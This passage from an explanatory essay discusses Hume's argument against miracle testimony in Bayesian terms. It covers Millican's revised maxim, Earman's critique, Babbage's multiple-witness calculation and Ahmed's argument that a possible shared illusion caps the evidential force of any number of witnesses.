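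Charles Babbage, the mathematician who designed early mechanical computers, suggested this inequality as one reading of Hume in the 1830s. Earman rejects it because it is neither necessary nor sufficient for establishing an event. He is right that it is not necessary without the side condition, as the earlier example of an event with a prior of 0.4 showed. For a miracle, however, the side condition is easy to meet. If the prior is one in a hundred million, the condition holds as long as the witness has at least a one in a hundred million chance of failing to report the miracle. Even if the condition fails, step 1 implies that the false-report rate is below P(M)/P(not-M), which is almost equal to P(M) when P(M) is tiny.

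He is also right that the inequality is not sufficient. Suppose an event has a prior of 1 in 1,000 and a false-report rate of 1 in 2,000, but the witness would report a real occurrence only one time in ten. The inequality holds, yet the report raises the event's probability only to about 0.17. Millican offers his revision only as a necessary condition, so it can give us grounds to reject testimony but does not guarantee that we should believe testimony that passes. If a witness would almost certainly report a real miracle, the inequality is nearly sufficient too.

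### False reports of religious miracles

The revised maxim is less ambitious than the general check on superstition that Hume wanted. We cannot use it to dismiss a miracle report without asking how likely people are to tell such a story when it is false. Millican observes that Hume's argument then depends less on the first part of his essay, on probability, and more on the second, on human psychology and the history of miracle reports.

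In the second part, Hume argues that people enjoy surprise and wonder, and enjoy passing on exciting stories. A religious believer may imagine something that did not happen, or knowingly tell a false story "for the sake of promoting so holy a cause". Hume adds that people have exposed many forged miracles, and that miracle stories abound chiefly among peoples he calls ignorant and barbarous. Each point is a reason to set P(t|not-M) fairly high for religious miracles.

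There are also reasons to think that errors about miracles are not spread evenly. Millican gives the example of someone looking across a foggy Scottish loch at twilight, who may be far more likely to mistake a floating log for a monster than a monster for a log. A religious enthusiast's errors tend towards the story she wants to tell, like those of the lottery witness with a side bet.

Details strengthen a report only if a false story would be less likely to contain them than a true one. A believer might argue that the details of a miracle story make it as unlikely to be a mistake as the report about Foinavon. Details do lower the false-report rate, since fewer false stories will contain all of them, but they also lower the prior, since fewer real events would match. For example, a resurrection in a named village on a named day is less probable than a resurrection somewhere at some time.

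Earman sets out the argument with his illustrative prior of one in a hundred million. The witness is a religious believer who would almost certainly report such a miracle if she saw it, so her testimony can establish it only if her false-report rate is below about one in a hundred million. But believers can deceive themselves or be deceived, and some will lie to win converts. Even with a false-report rate of one in a million, the miracle would have a probability of only about 1%.

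Earman finds common sense in this argument and points out that it requires only Price's concession that miracles tempt people to deceive themselves and others, not Hume's principle that improbability always weakens testimony.

### Who sets the numbers?

Earman nevertheless denies that the argument proves what Hume wanted, since probability theory does not determine the false-report rate. Many Bayesians are personalists, who require little more than that our degrees of belief obey the rules of probability. One personalist may think that religious witnesses often report miracles that never happened, while another may trust certain witnesses enough to put the rate below 10⁻⁸. Both are coherent, and they will reach opposite conclusions about the same testimony.

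Other Bayesians want to base their probabilities on observed frequencies. Earman replies that there are too few undisputed data on actual religious miracles. We could look at how often similar witnesses are wrong about things we can check, but there is no accepted rule for deciding which witnesses are similar. Earman imagines witnesses who think faith should not rest on miracles and are determined to keep false ones out of the record. These witnesses might very rarely report a miracle falsely, even if religious enthusiasts in general do so often.

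He also finds Hume's survey of miracle stories too crude to supply the data, because it gives too little information to tell whether the witnesses were deceived. Even a complete list of exposed miracles would not give us the false-report rate, because we would also need to know how often people could have told such a story and did not.

Earman's objection refutes the claim that probability theory alone rules out belief in religious miracles. It does less damage to the revised maxim, which shows what believing a report commits us to without fixing any numbers. Someone who accepts Earman's prior and still believes the witness must put the witness's false-report rate below about that prior. Others can challenge that estimate with evidence of error and fraud. Earman thinks no actual testimony has made a religious miracle probable, but he presents this as his own judgment, not as a result of Bayesian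 reasoning.

A believer could also reject the prior. Millican points out that Christians agree with Hume that the dead ordinarily stay dead, but believe God made one exception. Counting ordinary deaths does not tell us how likely God was to make it. Hume answers that we know God only through our experience of nature's usual course, so God's power does not make a miracle "a whit more probable". Millican rejects this answer because miracles are supposed to be exceptions to that course. He argues that if the stars spelled out religious messages, it could be rational to believe that an invisible intelligence had arranged them, although no well-attested event of this kind has occurred.

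## Can enough witnesses establish a miracle?

Several witnesses who agree might establish a miracle even if no single witness is reliable enough to do so. One positive test gave Fred, the hypochondriac, only a 1 in 1,002 chance of having a rare genetic condition. Suppose he takes the test again, and that its errors are independent, so one mistake does not make another more likely. A second positive result multiplies the odds by 999 again, which makes them almost even. A third makes it 99.9% likely that he has the condition.

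People tried to calculate the force of agreeing witnesses well before Hume wrote. An anonymous 1699 essay in the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* gave a formula: if each of N witnesses' reports alone gives an event probability a, together they give it probability 1 − (1 − a)^N. Seven witnesses whose reports each made an event 10% likely would together make it 52% likely. Earman finds such reasoning seductive but potentially misleading. The formula takes the probability that the event did not happen, given each report alone, and multiplies these probabilities together. We could just as well multiply the probabilities that it did happen, which gives a^N, and every extra witness would then make the event less likely.

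*The True Title of Bayes's Essay* (2013) describes Richard Price's dissertation on miracles as a direct challenge to Hume, who Price thought had underestimated how far multiple independent but fallible witnesses can overcome a great improbability. Charles Babbage later calculated this effect in his *Ninth Bridgewater Treatise* (second edition, 1838).

### Babbage's calculation

Babbage began with witnesses who are each wrong one time in a hundred. Two such witnesses, if independent, will both be wrong about one time in 10,000, and six will all be wrong about one time in a trillion. He put the odds against a resurrection, judged from experience alone, at 200 billion to 1. Six witnesses agreeing in error would therefore be five times as improbable as a dead man coming back to life.

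This was only a popular illustration, and Babbage knew that a proper calculation also had to include the event's prior probability. He took the prior from the rule that after m cases without an exception, the chance of an exception in the next case is 1/(m + 2). He set m at a trillion and supposed that each witness tells ten truths for every falsehood. Each report of a resurrection then multiplies its odds by ten, so 13 witnesses are enough to make the resurrection more probable than not.

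Babbage also tried the stricter condition that Earman attributes to Price, P(M) > P(not-M|t), which raises the number of witnesses needed to 25. If the witnesses tell a hundred truths for every falsehood, 13 are enough. Babbage concluded that on any interpretation of Hume's maxim, some finite number of witnesses can satisfy it if they are independent and tell the truth more often than not.

### Multiplying the likelihood ratios

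Earman put Babbage's argument in a more general form. Suppose that each witness reports M with probability p if it happened and with probability q if it did not. Suppose also that the witnesses are conditionally independent, which means that once it is settled whether M occurred, one report gives no information about whether the next witness will report M. The probability that n witnesses all report M is then p^n if it happened and q^n if it did not. Bayes' theorem in its odds form becomes

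posterior odds = prior odds × (p/q)^n

If we use Earman's illustrative prior of one in a hundred million, with p at 0.9 and q at 0.1, each witness multiplies the odds by nine. Eight witnesses multiply them by about 43 million, which raises the probability of M to only 0.30. A ninth witness raises the factor to about 387 million and the probability to 0.79. With twelve witnesses, the probability is above 0.999. A smaller prior only increases the number of witnesses we need, unless it is zero or infinitesimal.

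Earman requires only that the witnesses have what he calls minimal reliability, meaning that p is greater than q. Witnesses who report a miracle 90% of the time when it happens and 80% of the time when it does not are nearly worthless individually, but 157 of them would overcome a prior of one in a hundred million. Earman suggests that people have often missed how weak this requirement is because Laplace seems to have assumed that q equals 1 − p. On that assumption, p exceeds q only if p exceeds one half, so the witnesses would have to be right more often than wrong.

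If p equals q, the number of witnesses makes no difference, and if q is larger, each new witness makes the miracle less likely. When witnesses differ in quality, their likelihood ratios must also not approach 1 too quickly, or even infinitely many witnesses might increase the odds by only a small factor.

### Witnesses to different miracles

Religions usually claim many miracles, each with its own witnesses. Holder (1998), in *Hume on miracles*, argues that testimony can accumulate in this case too. Even if each testimony is "nonmiraculous" in Hume's sense, meaning that its being false would not be miraculous, the testimonies together can in principle make it highly probable that a single miracle occurred, or that at least one of a set did.

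A numerical example illustrates the second result. If each of 69 reported miracles has a probability of only 1% given the testimony, and the cases are independent, the probability that none happened is 0.99^69, or just under one half. It is then more likely than not that at least one happened, although we could not say which.

But the cases probably do bear on one another. If we learned that the first 68 reports were false, we would trust the 69th less. Earman shows that two witnesses to different miracles make it more likely that some miracle occurred than either would alone, provided that each witness is minimally reliable and responds only to what happened in front of her, and that one miracle would make the other more probable. But this probability approaches certainty as the reports multiply only if each new testimony is strong enough to overcome the doubt created by supposing that none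 of the earlier miracles happened. Earman considers this result much weaker than the one for many witnesses to a single event.

### Do we know that the witnesses are independent?

Earman does not believe every story with many witnesses. He notes that opinion polls show an alarming share of Americans believe aliens have abducted them, but even hundreds of millions of such witnesses would not persuade him. A very low prior cannot explain his doubt, because enough independent witnesses would overcome it, and he thinks it would be rash to rule out alien visitors altogether. His main objection is that the witnesses are not independent. He takes the similarity between their drawings of their captors as evidence of media influence. He also doubts that they are minimally reliable, and compares them to people at a faith-healing meeting, where collective hysteria overwhelms critical judgment.

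Earman adds that only empirical research could support these doubts, and he still sees no obstacle in principle to finding independent witnesses to a miracle.

Millican finds this complacent. He argues that the witnesses must be independent and that we must know they are. When followers of a religion tell a miracle story that favours it, our experience of human nature will almost always make it more reasonable to suspect collusion or a shared delusion than to believe the story. Millican is also puzzled by Earman's talk of arranging circumstances to secure independence, and asks whether we are supposed to set up a rigorous experiment and then wait for a miracle.

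In his first letter to the Corinthians, Paul says that more than 500 people saw the risen Jesus. *Hume, Miracles and the Many Witnesses Objection* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018) points out that this is one report that there were 500 witnesses, not 500 reports. The four Gospels are also not independent reports, since the later writers drew on the earlier ones and on a shared oral tradition.

### Witnesses in sealed cells

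Ahmed (2015) argues in *Hume and the Independent Witnesses* that even without these practical difficulties, the witnesses would lack the kind of independence that could challenge Hume's argument.

In his thought experiment, which Philosophical Disquisitions quotes, a self-proclaimed prophet has predicted a miracle on a certain stage at a certain time. Many witnesses watch the stage, each alone in a sealed cell. They are sceptical, honest and sensible, and have never had contact with one another, even indirectly. Each writes down what she sees and leaves the report in her cell, which locks behind her. When we collect the reports, they all describe a man of about 150 pounds walking across a large tank of water with nothing else to support him.

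Nobody has colluded or heard anyone else's story. But the formula with (p/q)^n requires two other things:

- If we knew that M happened, reports of M from any number of witnesses would not change how strongly we expect the next witness to report it.
- If we knew that M did not happen, reports of M from any number of witnesses would not change how strongly we expect the next witness to report it.

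To see why the second condition fails, suppose you are the man on the stage and you used a trick, but you don't know how convincing it was. The first report you read describes a miracle, so the trick fooled at least one sensible person, and you now think it more likely to have fooled the next. After twenty such reports, you would be surprised to find a witness who saw through it. No witness influenced another, but their errors all depend on how convincing the trick was.

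The first condition can fail in a similar way, since each correct report is evidence that people in the cells had a clear view. But this failure makes unanimous reports more likely if the miracle was real, so it does not help the sceptic, whose case depends on the second condition failing.

That condition fails because "M did not happen" covers different situations. There may have been no trick, so that each witness would have to make her own mistake, or there may have been an illusion good enough to fool everyone. Unanimous reports soon make the first situation very improbable, but they do not help us distinguish a perfect illusion from a miracle, because we would expect the same reports from both. If the illusion was likelier than the miracle at the start, it remains likelier however many reports we read.

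### A limit that more witnesses cannot overcome

The following numbers are an invented illustration, not Ahmed's. Keep the prior of one in a hundred million, with p at 0.9 and q at 0.1. Now add that if M did not happen, there is a chance c of 1 in 10,000 that a shared illusion makes every witness report it. Without such an illusion, the witnesses err independently, as before. The probability that n witnesses all report M falsely is then

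c + (1 − c) × 0.1^n

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first does not. The probability that the witnesses would all report a miracle if it had happened is at most 1, so the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/c, or 10,000. The posterior probability of M therefore stays below about 1 in 10,000 for any number of witnesses.

| Witnesses, all reporting M | Probability of M if they are conditionally independent | Probability of M if a shared illusion is possible | Chance that the next witness reports M if it did not happen and a shared illusion is possible |
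|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 11 million | 1 in 11 million | 10% |
| 4 | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 30,000 | 55% |
| 5 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 19,000 | 92% |
| 9 | 0.79 | 1 in 26,000 | over 99.9% |
| 100 | almost 1 | 1 in 380 million | almost 100% |

The last column shows the effect that Ahmed describes. The first false report has a probability of only 10%, but after five false reports a sixth is almost certain. The sixth report is therefore hardly evidence for M, since we would fully expect it even if M did not happen.

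From the sixth witness on, each further report makes M slightly less likely. One witness in ten would miss a real miracle, so we should expect some dissenters among a hundred, whereas the illusion would produce none. This decline disappears if we assume that everyone would report a real miracle, but the limit of 10,000 remains.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern in archaeological evidence, legal evidence and the repeated tests that cryptographers use to check whether a number is prime. In each case they allowed for a systemic failure, one that affects the whole body of evidence. Even a low rate of such failure made high confidence very difficult to achieve, and apparently stronger evidence could reduce confidence. They also found that some analyses of the prime-number tests had ignored this possibility and so underestimated the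 rate of false negatives by a factor of up to 2^80.

If a shared illusion is possible, Hume's comparison applies again, this time to the witnesses as a group. Suppose there are many witnesses, all of whom would report a real miracle, and let c be the chance of an error that would mislead them all. The posterior odds of the miracle are then very nearly P(M) to c, so their testimony can establish the miracle only if its prior probability, P(M), is greater than c. This agrees with Millican's revised maxim if t stands for the whole set of reports, since P(t|not-M) cannot be less than c.

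Collusion, a common delusion or a legend that everyone has heard would have the same effect as a trick. The calculation also supports Millican's point that we must know the witnesses to be independent. If we don't know this, we have to allow for the chance that they are not, even if they are in fact independent. A chance of 1 in 10,000 is enough to impose the limit.

Babbage and Earman's theorem is still correct, since it concerns conditionally independent witnesses. Babbage restricted his argument to independent witnesses and added that nobody had yet collected enough facts about collusion to treat it mathematically. But the theorem does not imply that enough honest people who have never met could establish any miracle.

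### Ruling out the shared error

More witnesses in more cells would not help, but witnesses elsewhere might. Philosophical Disquisitions suggests people who helped set up the stage, or who watched from above and below the tank, and saw no sign of trickery. In the illustration, the illusion starts out 10,000 times as likely as the miracle. If an inspector under the tank who would miss the trick one time in a hundred finds nothing, the illusion is only about 100 times as likely. Three such inspections would make the miracle about 100 times as likely as the illusion, provided a trick that escapes one inspection is no more likely to escape the others. A very good trick might well escape all three, so it matters that the inspectors look for different things.

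The same reasoning explains why scientists and courts value different kinds of evidence. If a suspect has an innocent explanation for his DNA being at a crime scene, having ten more laboratories confirm that the DNA is his does not strengthen the case against him. No number of people who say aliens abducted them would convince Earman, but he says that pieces of a flying saucer would sway him.

In *Hume on Miracles and UFOs*, Smith and Jonathan think that some UFO sightings already have such support, because trained pilots, radar operators and measuring instruments seem to agree about objects that no known phenomenon explains. They conclude that Hume's argument fails here. Radar is not subject to the optical illusions that might deceive a pilot, so a pilot's report combined with radar is stronger evidence than two pilots' reports. But the combination excludes only the errors that the two sources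 do not share, and an object that nobody can identify need not be breaking a law of nature.

Hume's examples fit this picture fairly well. He imagines that authors in all languages describe eight days of darkness over the whole earth, beginning on 1 January 1600, and that travellers from every country bring back the same tradition. He says we ought to accept this as certain. He then imagines that Queen Elizabeth's physicians, her court and Parliament all declare that she died and returned to the throne after a month in the grave. Here he would not have "the least inclination to believe", since the "knavery and folly of men" are so common. A single court could conspire, but it is hard to think of a conspiracy or mistake that would produce the same story in every country. Hume also treats the cases differently because he thought the darkness less contrary to what we know of nature.

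Millican combines the first example with his own case of stars that spell out a religious message. He thinks testimony for such a miracle could be convincing if people in all inhabited lands had recorded the message and their reports had reached England by ship, with no realistic possibility of collusion. He suspects that Hume would have agreed.

Ahmed's argument also depends on a shared illusion being more likely than the miracle before any testimony is heard. Someone who gives the miracle a prior of 1 in 1,000, and a shared illusion a chance of 1 in 10,000, could reach a probability of about 0.91 for the miracle after hearing enough witnesses who would be sure to report a real one. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, Ahmed answers that Hume was addressing people who are at least slightly sceptical, and that most believers should be sceptical about any given report because they accept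 only a small share of claimed miracles. This is a good answer when believers had no particular reason to expect the reported miracle. It is weaker against believers who think they did, since they may consider the miracle more likely than a shared error before hearing any witnesses.
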